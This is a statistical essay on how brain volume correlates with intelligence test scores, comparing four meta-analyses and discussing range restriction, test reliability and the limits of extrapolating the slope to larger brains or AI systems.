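# Brain volume and intelligence test scores in humans as evidence about returns to size

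## Brain volume, test scores and the question of returns to size

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled data from more than 26,000 people and estimated the correlation at 0.24. Other researchers argue for a figure near 0.40. These correlations imply that brain volume accounts for about 6% and 16% of the variation in scores, respectively.

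Either way, most of the variation in test scores has other sources. That could mean that size matters little for intelligence, or that human brains differ too little in size for its effect to show. The answer matters for estimating how much ability a much larger brain or artificial network would gain. "Returns to size" means the gain in cognitive ability that a given proportional increase in size causes.

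### Two readings of a small correlation

If the figure is taken at face value, people with unusually large brains do only a little better on tests than people with unusually small ones. On this reading, extra brain tissue adds little ability, and a mind several times larger than a human one would be only somewhat more capable. A far more capable mind would need a better design. Some evidence from outside human testing supports this view. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, quoted in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, thinks it "very likely" that adding brain cells indefinitely runs into diminishing returns. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, from comparisons between species, that intelligence rises so slowly with brain size that a visible difference takes a great many more neurons. Millidge thinks this matters because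 the returns to greater intelligence near the human level help determine whether an AI could set off a runaway increase in its own ability.

The other reading starts from the fact that human brains are similar in size. Within either sex, the standard deviation of brain volume is only about 8% of the mean. Suppose a dealer's cars all had engines between 1.9 and 2.1 liters. Engine size would predict little of the difference in their top speeds, because weight, tires and state of repair would matter more, but this wouldn't show that a six-liter engine adds nothing. On this reading, the human correlation is poor evidence about a brain three or ten times the usual size, and the gain from such an increase could be slight or enormous. A reader commenting on Econlib's *Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky’s debate on the future of superintelligence* applied the point to AI, arguing that ten times as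 many neurons would lie far beyond anything observed in people, so the limits of intelligence should lie well above the human level. That conclusion goes too far, because a narrow range of sizes is a reason to distrust extrapolation in either direction.

The correlation alone is not enough to decide between the readings, because it depends both on how much a given amount of extra brain volume raises scores and on how much brain volume varies compared with everything else that affects scores. A weak effect over a wide range of sizes can produce the same correlation as a strong effect over a narrow range. Once we know the spread of sizes, we can calculate the slope, which is the expected change in score for a given change in volume, but only for the sizes that people have.

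Both readings also rest on the assumption that larger brains cause higher scores, which may be false or only partly true. A well-fed child may grow a larger brain and, for separate reasons, do better on tests. Nutrition would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects both, and the correlation could persist even if returns to size were zero. The strength of the association, its cause and whether it extends beyond the human range therefore each need separate evidence.

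### How much human brains vary

Researchers measure the volume of a living brain with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses magnetic fields and radio waves to build a three-dimensional picture of the head from small boxes called voxels. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) used scans whose voxels were one-millimeter cubes. Software sorts the voxels into gray matter (largely the cell bodies of neurons and their local connections), white matter (the long insulated fibers that link distant regions) and cerebrospinal fluid (the liquid in and around the brain). Researchers then add up the voxels to get a volume.

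Research teams differ over what to count as brain volume. Nave and colleagues included cerebrospinal fluid, while Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, counted only gray and white matter. Both teams used data from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British adults, where volumes measured with and without the fluid correlate at 0.91.

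Intracranial volume, unlike brain volume, includes everything inside the skull: brain tissue, fluid, veins and the tough membrane under the bone. Royle, Booth and colleagues (2013), in *Estimated maximal and current brain volume predict cognitive ability in old age*, outlined it with a semi-automatic program and corrected the outline by hand. It is useful because it stays nearly fixed in adulthood while the brain shrinks. In a set of 416 healthy adults that they examined, brain tissue filled 84.7% of the space at ages 18 to 28 and 70.6% at ages 84 to 96. An old person's intracranial volume therefore roughly indicates how large their brain was at its peak, although the inner surface of the skull can thicken with age, most often in women after menopause, as *Influence of thickening of the inner skull table on intracranial volume measurement* points out. In young adults the choice of measure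 hardly matters, since the two correlate at 0.96 in the *Brain Genomics Superstruct Project initial data release*.

In *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance*, Miller and Penke (2007) combined 11 MRI studies of 2,717 healthy adults and found a mean brain volume of 1,261 cubic centimeters and a standard deviation of 104, averaged over the two sexes. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore 8.2%. In *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain*, Ritchie, Cox and colleagues (2018) reported volumes for 5,216 UK Biobank participants that imply almost the same spread.

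| Sample | Mean (cm³) | Standard deviation (cm³) | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Miller and Penke | 1,317 | 106 | 8.1% |
| Women, Miller and Penke | 1,180 | 100 | 8.5% |
| Men, Ritchie and colleagues | 1,234 | 98 | 8.0% |
| Women, Ritchie and colleagues | 1,116 | 90 | 8.0% |
| Both sexes together, Cox and colleagues | 1,168 | 111 | 9.5% |

The last figure is higher because men's brains are larger on average, so combining the sexes widens the spread. The means are less reliable than the percentages. In the studies Miller and Penke collected, the average for healthy men ranges from 1,113 to 1,438 cubic centimeters, and much of that variation probably comes from differences in age, scanners and rules about what counts as brain.

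About 95% of people have a brain volume within two standard deviations of the mean. With a coefficient of variation of 8.2%, a brain at the top of that range is about 40% larger than one at the bottom. The extremes are further apart. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* gives a difference of up to 800 grams between the smallest and largest human brains, around a mean of about 1,300 grams. *The heritability of vocal tract structures estimated from structural MRI* describes scans of 632 Dutch people aged 11 to 93. Their intracranial volumes ranged from 890 to 1,890 cubic centimeters, so the largest was a little more than twice the smallest.

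Miller and Penke compare a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimeters with a chimpanzee brain of 400, a third of the volume. It would take about fourteen successive increases of 8.2%, one human standard deviation, to get from the chimpanzee volume to the human one. Few people are more than two standard deviations from the human average.

### What the test scores measure

An IQ score gives a person's standing among people of the same age. Test makers set the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 puts someone in roughly the top 2%. People who do well on one mental test, such as spotting the missing piece of a pattern, tend to do well on others, such as continuing a series of numbers. Researchers extract a common factor from these correlations, which psychologists call general intelligence, or g. Cox and colleagues extracted g from four tests, including a timed exercise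 in matching symbols to digits and a set of verbal and numerical questions ("Bud is to flower as child is to?"). It accounted for about a third of the variation in the four scores. An IQ score is an estimate of g, and some tests give a better estimate than others.

Tests also have limited reliability, so the same person gets somewhat different scores on different days. UK Biobank's short reasoning test has 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and Nave and colleagues found that scores from separate sittings correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. This noise makes any real association look weaker. With a reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.30 between brain volume and ability would be measured as about 0.24.

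A correlation, written r, runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities vary together in a given group. If r is 0.24 and both quantities follow bell curves, the larger-brained of two people picked at random has the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if r is zero. The square of the correlation, called the variance explained, is the share of the spread in one quantity that the other predicts. For a correlation of 0.24, it is about 0.06, or 6%. Guessing people's IQs from their brain volumes would then give a typical error of 14.6 points, compared with 15 from guessing 100 for everyone.

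The 6% is a share of variance, which is an average of squared deviations over a whole group, so it cannot be converted into a share of the IQ points separating two people. Pietschnig and colleagues make this conversion when they attribute 0.9 points of a ten-point gap between two people to brain size on the 6% estimate, and 2.4 points on the 16% estimate.

A deeper limit is that IQ ranks people against one another and has no natural zero. Brain volume has a true zero, so "three times as large" has a plain meaning. But someone who scores 130 is not 30% smarter than someone who scores 100, as Haier (2014) explains in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*. Nor is a rise from 100 to 103 the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* goes further and treats the scores as at best an ordering, so equal gaps in points need not be equal gaps in ability.

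The standard deviation of IQ is 15 by convention, and it would still be 15 if the real differences in ability between people were ten times larger. A researcher can find out how many IQ points go with an 8% larger brain, but cannot work out the returns to size from those points alone, because they don't measure how much more such a brain can do.

### From skulls to scanners

Attempts to tie intelligence to head size are much older than intelligence tests. In the 1830s anatomists measured the capacity of skulls by filling them with seed. Friedrich Tiedemann, an anatomist at Heidelberg, found no difference between Africans and Europeans that could support ranking one above the other. Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician who believed that the human races had separate origins, sorted his large collection of skulls by race, averaged their capacities and put Europeans at the top. Morton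 had no measure of intelligence but treated capacity as if it were one, and defenders of slavery used his work.

The modern correlation does not support that argument, because a correlation within a group does not explain a difference between groups. For example, Nave and colleagues write that people of northwest European descent might have slightly larger brains and slightly higher scores than other people in a sample, even though the difference in scores came mainly from better schools and health care. Men and women also differ in average brain volume, by 1.41 standard deviations, yet Cox and colleagues note that their average intelligence differs little or not at all.

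Later in the nineteenth century, Francis Galton and others began measuring the heads of living people instead of skulls. They recorded the height, width or circumference of the head and used school or university results in place of test scores. Psychometric tests, introduced in the early 1900s, improved the measurement of intelligence, but external head size remained a poor measure of brain size because it includes bone, muscle and skin. One review of such work found a correlation of about 0.19 between external head size and intelligence, according to *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, compared with 0.33 in a later analysis of MRI studies.

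Lee Willerman and colleagues published the first MRI study of brain size and IQ in 1991. According to *Brain Size and Intelligence*, a short summary that comes with the study's data, they picked 20 men and 20 women with IQs of about 130 or higher, or about 103 or lower, from a pool of psychology students with very high or very low college entrance scores. A computer counted the non-black pixels in 18 horizontal slices of each head. Among the men, the count correlated with IQ at 0.51, and at 0.65 after an adjustment for body size. Among the women, the correlation was 0.33 before the adjustment and 0.35 after, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The adjusted correlation for all 40 students was also 0.51, which may be why some later authors report that number for the men and others for the whole sample.

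A correlation of 0.51 would mean that brain volume explains about a quarter of the variation in IQ, but the study's design inflated it. The team left out the middle of the distribution, where most people are, which widened the spread of scores and raised the correlation. The men's IQs in the published data have a standard deviation of 25 points, compared with 15 in the general population. The standard correction for this difference lowers 0.51 to about 0.34, and Miller and Penke list the study at 0.35. Even in this sample the relationship was loose, and the man with the second-largest brain had an IQ of 103. With only 20 men, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.8. Most later studies found correlations in the lower half of that range.

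## What a correlation says about the effect of a larger brain

A correlation has no units, so 0.24 does not show by itself how many IQ points higher people with larger brains score. To find that, a researcher calculates the slope from the correlation, the spread of IQ and the spread of brain volume.

### From correlation to slope

Imagine a chart with one dot per person, brain volume along the bottom and IQ up the side. The slope is the steepness of the straight line that best fits the dots, meaning the line with the smallest squared errors in IQ. It equals the covariance of volume and IQ (the average product of each person's distances from the two means) divided by the square of the standard deviation of volume. The correlation is the same covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It follows that

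slope = r × (standard deviation of IQ) ÷ (standard deviation of volume)

If brain volume and test score are both measured in standard deviations, the slope of the regression line equals the correlation, r. With a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score, on average, 0.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.6 IQ points (0.24 × 15).

In the studies that Miller and Penke combined, brain volume has a standard deviation of 104 cubic centimeters, or 8.2% of the mean. The slope is then about 3.5 IQ points per 100 cubic centimeters, or 0.44 points for each 1% of extra volume. People two standard deviations above the mean have brains about 40% larger than people two standard deviations below it, and their average IQ would be about 14 points higher. Individual scores vary around the average for a given brain volume with a standard deviation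 of 14.6 points, so many people with large brains score below average.

The formula can be checked against a slope that Nave and colleagues published. In UK Biobank, they found that people with 100 cubic centimeters more gray and white matter scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on reasoning, or about 2.6 points on the IQ scale. Their coefficient for this measure was 0.18, and Cox and colleagues give its standard deviation as 111 cubic centimeters. From these values, the formula gives 2.4 points, which is close. When Nave and colleagues included cerebrospinal fluid in brain volume, the slope fell to 0.14 standard deviations, or 2.1 points, because volumes that include fluid vary more. A slope per cubic centimeter is therefore meaningful only if brain volume is defined.

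The spread in brain volume also has to describe the same group as the correlation. The 8.2% figure is the spread within one sex, so it suits a correlation among men or among women. Nave and colleagues' coefficient is based on the spread of both sexes together, about 9.5%. Using 8.2% with that coefficient makes the slope too steep by about a sixth.

### Doubling the brain

For a brain of twice the average volume, about 2,520 cubic centimeters, the same arithmetic gives an answer that depends on the assumed shape of the relationship between volume and test scores.

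One option is to assume that every extra cubic centimeter adds the same number of points. Doubling the brain's volume increases it by 12.2 standard deviations of 8.2% each. At 3.6 points per standard deviation, the gain would be about 44 points.

Another option is to assume that every 1% increase in volume adds the same number of IQ points, so every doubling does too. IQ is then linear in the logarithm of volume. For a spread this narrow, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of volume is almost equal to the coefficient of variation, 0.082. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so a doubling is an increase of about 8.5 standard deviations and adds about 30 points.

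The table repeats the calculation for two other correlations. The lowest comes from Nave and colleagues, and the highest is other researchers' estimate for the best intelligence tests. All three rows use a spread of 8.2%.

| Correlation | IQ points per standard deviation of volume | Doubled brain, linear in volume | Doubled brain, linear in log volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 2.9 | 35 points | 24 points |
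| 0.24 | 3.6 | 44 points | 30 points |
| 0.40 | 6.0 | 73 points | 51 points |

With the wider spread of 9.5%, the gains for a correlation of 0.24 fall to 38 and 26 points. For a correlation of 0.19, where the wider spread is the correct one to use, they fall to 30 and 21 points.

Each of these figures assumes that the line continues unchanged to a size at which nobody has observed a healthy human brain, so none of them is a prediction. Within the normal range, the linear and logarithmic assumptions are hard to tell apart. For a brain two standard deviations above average, they give gains of 7.2 and 6.7 points respectively, while individuals scatter by 14.6 points around either line. But for a brain ten times the average size, the linear assumption gives a gain of about 395 points and the logarithmic one about 101. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses a similar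 logarithmic extrapolation over a factor of ten as one rough guide to what more computation would do for an AI.

### Why the correlation depends on the spread

*Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a page of statistics teaching material, gives an example in which age explains a large part of the variance in reading ability among children aged 5, 10 and 15, but very little among children aged 10, 10.2 and 10.4. Children learn to read at the same pace in both cases, and only the spread of ages differs.

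The same thing would happen with brains. If we assume for this example that size is a cause of IQ, differences in size currently produce a standard deviation of 3.6 IQ points, and everything else produces one of 14.6. The squares of standard deviations from independent causes add, so the total is the square root of 3.6² + 14.6², or about 15. The correlation is 3.6 divided by 15, or 0.24.

Suppose that the logarithm of brain volume varied three times as much, while the effect of each 1% of volume and all the other causes stayed the same. People two standard deviations below and above the middle would have brains of about 770 and 2,060 cubic centimeters. Differences in brain size would produce a standard deviation of 10.8 points in test scores. The total standard deviation would rise to 18.1 points, and the correlation would be 10.8 divided by 18.1, or about 0.60. Brain size would explain 35%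 of the variance instead of 6%, although an 8% larger brain would still add the same number of points.

If the spread of sizes changes by a factor k, the new correlation is

kr ÷ √(1 − r² + k²r²)

Halving the spread of brain sizes would lower the correlation from 0.24 to 0.12, again without changing the effect of size. The slope is therefore better evidence of that effect than the correlation is. At 30 points or more per doubling, the effect is substantial if the slope is causal and holds across a full doubling.

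*How wide is human level intelligence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, considers how widely neuron counts would have to vary to produce all human differences in intelligence by themselves. For brain volume, the formula implies that the spread of log volume would have to be 1 ÷ 0.24, or about 4.2, times what it is now. Someone with an IQ of 115 would then have a brain 41% larger than someone with an IQ of 100. Hardly anyone's brain is 41% above average, so a difference of 15 points is far more likely to come from other causes.

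Choosing people by their test scores changes the slope as well as the correlation. Suppose a university admits students whose IQs have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15. A researcher who studies only these students would find a correlation of about 0.16 instead of 0.24. The slope would fall from 3.6 points per standard deviation of volume to about 1.7, because the university has turned away most of the people whose scores would have shown the difference between larger and smaller brains. Willerman's choice of high and low scorers made the slope larger than it is in the general population.

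Researchers can correct for such selection with the formula above, using the ratio of the two IQ spreads as k. This lowers the correlation in Willerman's sample of men from 0.51 to about 0.34. The correction works only if the relationship is a straight line and scores scatter equally around it at every level. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of research on admissions tests, argues that researchers rarely test these assumptions and prefer corrections that raise their results to ones that lower them. For brain volume, this matters mostly for the higher estimates, some of which rely on such corrections.

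### Variance explained and the ten-point gap

Pietschnig and colleagues give two figures, 2.4 and 0.9 points, for how much of a ten-point IQ gap between two people is due to brain size. These are 16% and 6% of 15, the standard deviation of IQ. The calculation doesn't use the size of the gap, so it would also attribute 2.4 points of a 2-point gap to brain size.

The slope of test score on brain volume is 6.0 points per standard deviation of volume at a correlation of 0.40, and 3.6 points at 0.24. How much brain size contributes to the score gap between two people depends on the difference in their brain sizes. At a correlation of 0.24, the expected contribution is 3.6 points if the higher scorer's brain is one standard deviation larger. It is zero if their brains are the same size, and negative if the higher scorer has the smaller brain.

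If size is again taken as the cause, a correlation of 0.24 implies that brain size accounts for 0.6 points of a 10-point gap between two people, on average. Ten points is two-thirds of a standard deviation of IQ, so the higher scorers' brains are larger by an average of 0.24 × 0.67, or 0.16 standard deviations, which is about 17 cubic centimeters. Multiplying 0.16 by the slope of 3.6 points per standard deviation gives 0.6 points. With a correlation of 0.40, the same steps give 1.6 points. These averages are 6% and 16% of the gap, but few real pairs match them. With a correlation of 0.24, the higher scorer has the smaller brain in about 45% of such pairs.

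Squaring a correlation also distorts comparisons. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins each coin that lands heads up. The dime matters twice as much because it pays ten cents instead of five. The correlation with total winnings is 0.89 for the dime and 0.45 for the nickel, which preserves the two-to-one ratio. But the dime explains 80% of the variance in winnings and the nickel 20%, which makes the dime look four times as important.

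Similarly, in the dispute over brain volume, an increase from 6% to 16% of the variance makes size look nearly three times as important, but the slope rises only by two-thirds, from 3.6 to 6.0 points. Del Giudice (2021), in *Are we comparing apples or squared apples?*, argues that psychologists often exaggerate the differences between effects in this way, and admits having done so himself.

A factor that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* describes a trial in which aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack by about half but explained only 0.11% of the variance. Heart attacks were rare in both groups, and whether someone took aspirin did little to predict who would have one. This example doesn't show that brain size has a large effect, because a small share of variance is equally compatible with a small effect.

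### How unreliable tests lower the correlation

Luck in a test, such as a good guess or a bad night's sleep, is unrelated to brain volume, so it doesn't change the covariance of volume and score. But it increases the standard deviation of the scores, which lowers the correlation, because the correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If a test's reliability is 0.65, lasting differences between people account for 65% of the variance in scores, and the measured correlation is √0.65, or about 0.81, times its true value.

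To correct for random error in the test, a researcher divides the measured correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. If the measurement of brain volume also contains random error, the divisor is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Nave and colleagues corrected only for error in the reasoning test. Using the lowest reliability they found for it, 0.60, they raised their estimate of the correlation from 0.19 to 0.25.

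The effect of random error in test scores on the slope depends on the units. Replication Index's *Confused about Effect Sizes?* (2018) says that other writers on measurement error blur this distinction. If the score is a number of correct answers, luck in the test leaves the slope unchanged on average, because good and bad luck cancel out among people with any given brain volume. But test makers define an IQ point as one-fifteenth of the standard deviation of scores, and luck increases that standard deviation, so it reduces the slope in IQ points. A slope of 4.5 IQ points on a perfect test would shrink to 3.6 on a test with a reliability of 0.65. Random errors in measuring the brain flatten the slope in any units.

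A correction of this size would be too large for most of the studies behind the figure of 0.24. Pietschnig and colleagues write that brain scans and IQ tests are both typically highly reliable. Correcting for a reliability of 0.90, for example, would raise 0.24 to 0.25. The short tests in UK Biobank are generally less reliable. Fawns-Ritchie and Deary (2020), in *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests*, gave these tests to 160 people from outside the study and retested 52 of them four weeks later. The correlation between the two sittings averaged 0.55 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.89 depending on the test. Correcting a measured correlation of 0.19 for a reliability of 0.40 would raise it to 0.30, and correcting it for a reliability of 0.89 would raise it to 0.20.

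The reliability is itself an estimate, so the corrected correlation is less certain than the measured one. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, finds that the usual methods handle this uncertainty poorly in small samples and proposes a more cautious one. Short tests may also miss part of what longer tests measure. Fawns-Ritchie and Deary found that a general score from the UK Biobank tests correlated at 0.83 with a general score from standard tests. If the missing part is unrelated to brain size, a correlation of 0.30 on the standard tests would appear as 0.25 on the short ones.

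### What the extrapolation assumes

The slope describes differences between people, but the doubling calculation uses it to predict what would happen if one person's brain grew. This assumes that size causes the whole difference in scores. Nave and colleagues point out that people with larger brains may have had better schools and health care, and that using the brain may change its anatomy. If size caused only half of the slope, doubling an average brain would add 22 or 15 points instead of 44 or 30. Studies of siblings and of genes offer evidence about how much of the slope is causal.

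The calculation also requires the slope to stay the same far outside the measured range. The linear version certainly fails somewhere, because it implies that a person with no brain would have an IQ of 56. The logarithmic version avoids this problem, and another LessWrong post, *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, defends a similar rule for AI systems, in which IQ corresponds to the logarithm of training computation. But the human data do not establish the logarithmic version. Ability might level off a little above the largest normal brains, or it might rise faster once a brain is large enough for some new kind of thinking.

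Even within UK Biobank, the relationship may not be linear. Nave and colleagues write that it seems to be weaker, or absent, among people with the very smallest and very largest brains. Few people are at these extremes, and some may have medical conditions that affect both brain size and scores, so this may not be evidence about healthy brains of unusual size. It is still a reason to doubt extrapolations to larger brains, because they have to start from the upper end of the range.

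Larger samples would help little with this problem. In UK Biobank, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations of score per 100 cubic centimeters of gray and white matter. Under the linear assumption, doubling an average UK Biobank brain would therefore add between 26 and 32 points. Switching to the logarithmic assumption changes the result by more than the width of that range.

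Applying the slope to a doubled brain also assumes that the brain would be built and taught the way normal large brains are. Larger human brains have more of everything, including the long fibers that connect distant regions. The UK Biobank study *Intracranial volume* cites earlier work by the same team in which the parts of the brain kept a consistent relationship to skull volume over a large range of sizes. This supports the assumption that the parts grow together within the human range. It is unknown whether the same pattern would hold at twice the volume, where signals would have further to travel. People with large brains also have childhoods of the same length as everyone else's, so the slope describes extra tissue with about the same amount of experience. A brain of twice the size might need more experience to make full use of the extra tissue.

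Two people's brains also never differ only in size. A commenter on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* mentions the insulation of nerve fibers, the energy supply of cells and general bodily health, and contrasts people with artificial networks, which a researcher can train at several sizes with the same design. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, other features of the brain probably compensate for the difference in average size between men and women. The slope overstates the effect of size if larger brains also tend to be better in these other respects, and understates it if they tend to be worse.

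The last assumption is that an IQ point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, although IQ scores only rank people against one another. A gain of 73 points, the highest in the table, would take someone from the average to a level that about one person in two million reaches, but that rarity does not measure how much more the person could do. The linear figure for a tenfold brain is 395 points above the average, where there is nobody to rank against and the score has no agreed meaning.

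## Four meta-analyses and why they disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Researchers who quote a correlation between brain volume and intelligence usually take it from one of four meta-analyses. These include many of the same studies, but their main results range from 0.24 to about 0.40.

In *Big-brained people are smarter* (2005), Michael McDaniel estimated the correlation at 0.33. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, used four times as many samples and lowered the estimate to 0.24. Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, reanalyzed some of those samples and argued for about 0.40. In 2022, Pietschnig and colleagues responded with an analysis of a much larger collection and again found 0.24 for healthy people, or 0.29 after the kind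 of correction Gignac and Bates had called for.

| Meta-analysis | Participants | Samples | People | Uncorrected average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel, 2005 | Healthy | 37 | 1,530 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2015 | Healthy people and patients | 148 | over 8,000 | 0.24 | none |
| Gignac and Bates, 2017 | Healthy adults | 32 | 1,758 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022 | Healthy people and patients | 194 | 26,764 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
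| The same, healthy samples only | Healthy | 123 | 23,403 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The published abstract of *Brain volume and intelligence* (2017) gives the total of 1,758 people and the corrected average of 0.31. The uncorrected 0.27 comes from the accepted manuscript, where the 32 samples total 2,305 people and the corrected average is 0.30.

The uncorrected averages all lie between 0.23 and 0.29, so much of the disagreement comes from the corrections and the choice of intelligence tests.

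### Two ways to average

McDaniel, like Gignac and Bates, used a method that the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt developed. It is meant to correct errors that make correlations look too small, especially range restriction, which is the narrow spread of scores in samples such as university students.

The researcher first corrects each correlation with the formula given earlier for a change in spread, where k is the population's standard deviation of test scores divided by the sample's. The researcher then averages the corrected correlations, weighting each by the number of people in its sample.

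In a study from 2000, for instance, the IQs of 68 men had a standard deviation of 10.9 instead of 15, so k is 1.37. The correction raises their correlation from 0.35 to 0.46. In a sample of 22 women with a standard deviation of 8.7, it raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.79. In a group of 103 Turkish university students with a standard deviation of 18, on a test with a population standard deviation of 16, it lowers the correlation from 0.40 to 0.36.

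The correction's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the population standard deviation. For two studies that reported raw scores on a puzzle test, Gignac and Bates could not find that figure in the test's manual, so they used the standard deviation of Australian 17-year-olds. The men in one of those studies had an average age of 68.

Pietschnig and colleagues prefer a method named after the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin. They convert each correlation, as the study reported it, to a scale on which errors in either direction are about equally likely. They then average the results, weighting each by its precision, and convert the average back to a correlation. Because the weights allow for the possibility that the true correlation differs between samples, a sample of 4,000 people counts for more than a sample of 40, but less than a hundred times more.

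After averaging, meta-analysts look for publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish strong results more readily than weak ones. Publication bias makes an average too high, while range restriction, which can occur when most participants are students, usually makes it too low. An average free of one problem can therefore still be distorted by the other.

### The estimates of 2005 and 2015

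McDaniel included only samples of healthy people with whole-brain measurements and scores from well-established intelligence tests. According to Gignac and Bates, only 16 of the 37 samples had the standard deviation needed for the correction. Correcting those 16 raised the average from 0.29 to 0.33, and they think the full correction would have raised it further.

Even so, McDaniel's correlation was lower than the one Gignac and two colleagues found in 2003. They averaged 14 published samples with 858 people and got 0.37, or 0.43 with corrections where they could make them. McDaniel also found a stronger correlation in men (0.38) than in boys (0.22). The 2022 analysis found no such difference between age groups in its healthy samples, where the correlation was 0.24 both for children and adolescents and for adults.

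For their 2015 meta-analysis, Pietschnig and colleagues also wrote to researchers who had scanned and tested people but had not published the correlation, and many sent it. The analysis of overall intelligence included 120 samples. The published correlations averaged 0.30, close to McDaniel's figure, and the unpublished ones averaged 0.17.

The 2015 collection included patients with conditions such as schizophrenia and autism. Gignac and Bates object that illness lowers test scores by different amounts in different people, which hides part of any link with brain volume. The objection is reasonable, but including patients explains little of the disagreement, because the correlation also averaged 0.24 in the healthy samples, compared with 0.20 in the patients.

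### The case for 0.40

Gignac and Bates think the main problem is poor intelligence tests. Some studies used a single test, which misses part of g, as the short tests in UK Biobank do. Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, correlates with g at about 0.68, so a true correlation of 0.40 between brain volume and g could appear as about 0.27.

To test this idea, Gignac and Bates wrote a guide for rating how well a study measured g. An "excellent" measure has at least nine tests, covers at least three kinds of ability, such as vocabulary, reasoning and speed, and takes 40 minutes or more. A "fair" measure has one or two tests and takes 10 to 19 minutes, and a "good" one lies in between. After the correction for range, the average correlation in *Brain volume and intelligence* is 0.23 for fair measures, 0.32 for good ones and 0.39 for excellent ones. Even the best tests contain some random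 error, so they concluded that the true figure is 0.40 or more.

The 0.39 correlation comes from 13 samples totaling 565 people. The samples date from 1993 to 2011 and range in size from 14 to 80 people. The 95% confidence interval is 0.32 to 0.46. Before the correction for range, the average correlation across these samples was 0.34.

Gignac and Bates acknowledge that their guide is subjective, and two of their ratings show this. They list eight tests for each study, but rate a study of 19 people excellent, although the guide specifies nine for that rating, and a study of 100 people good. The larger study had a corrected correlation of 0.27, and moving it into the excellent group would lower that group's average from 0.39 to about 0.37. They also point out that studies with long tests may have had more experienced testers, in which case an effect of the testers' experience would be attributed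 to the length of the tests.

### The 2022 analysis

For the 2022 meta-analysis, Pietschnig and colleagues added 57 studies and more than tripled the number of people. They collected 454 correlations, including separate ones for verbal tests and for performance tests, which use tasks such as arranging blocks. The correlation averaged 0.20 for each type of test, slightly lower than for overall IQ.

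Some reports stated only that the correlation was not statistically significant. In 30 cases the researchers did not reply to a request for the number, so the team followed standard practice and entered zero. This probably lowers the averages slightly, because a correlation that misses significance in a small sample can still be well above zero.

The corrected and uncorrected averages for healthy people come from different sets of samples. The correction requires a standard deviation, which was reported for only 69 of the 123 healthy samples (9,057 of the 23,403 people). Part of the difference between 0.24 and 0.29 may therefore reflect which studies reported one.

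The team also calculated how much the result depends on choices that researchers can reasonably make in different ways. They considered five of them:

- adults, children or both
- healthy people, patients or both
- excellent tests, weaker tests or both
- four ways of expressing each correlation, one of them corrected for range
- four ways of averaging.

These choices give 432 reasonable meta-analyses (3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4). All of them produce positive correlations, ranging from 0.10 to 0.37, with most in the 0.20s. The most extreme results also have the widest confidence intervals.

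Pietschnig and colleagues also drew 100,000 random subsets of the healthy samples and averaged each one. Half of the averages fell between 0.24 and 0.26, so no single study has much influence on the result. They use this check as an argument against Gignac and Bates, because three quarters of the subsets averaged below 0.26. That argument is weak because a random subset contains about the same mixture of good and bad tests as the whole collection, so the check can't show what better tests would find. An estimate near the top of the 432 results could still be right if the studies behind it measured intelligence better.

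The new data support Gignac and Bates on test quality. In healthy people, the uncorrected correlation is 0.31 for excellent tests and 0.19 for good ones. The first figure comes from 51 samples with 3,364 people, about six times as many as Gignac and Bates had, and the correlation varies little across those samples. The average correlation for tests rated fair was 0.33, which doesn't fit the pattern, but only seven samples used them and the confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.47.

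The team's list of studies includes a 2019 paper by Elliott and colleagues with three groups. Among 596 people with an average age of 45 who took the Wechsler adult scale, one of the standard long IQ tests, the correlation was 0.35. In two groups in their early twenties who took shorter tests, it was 0.12 (1,163 people) and 0.16 (515 people). The groups also differed in age, so test quality may not fully explain the gap. But the 0.35 is uncorrected and comes from a recent sample of reasonable size, so not every high correlation comes from a small early study.

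The age of the studies probably explains some of the difference between excellent and good tests. When Pietschnig and colleagues controlled for each study's year and whether its result was published, the advantage of excellent tests over all others fell to about 0.06, roughly half the raw difference between excellent and good tests.

### Selective reporting and the decline effect

In a study of 20 people, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is above 0.44. If the true figure is 0.24, every significant result from a study of that size overestimates it by at least four fifths. Later, larger studies can detect weaker correlations, so the published figures fall over time. Psychologists call this the decline effect, and Willerman's 0.51 in 20 men is the kind of first result that leads to it.

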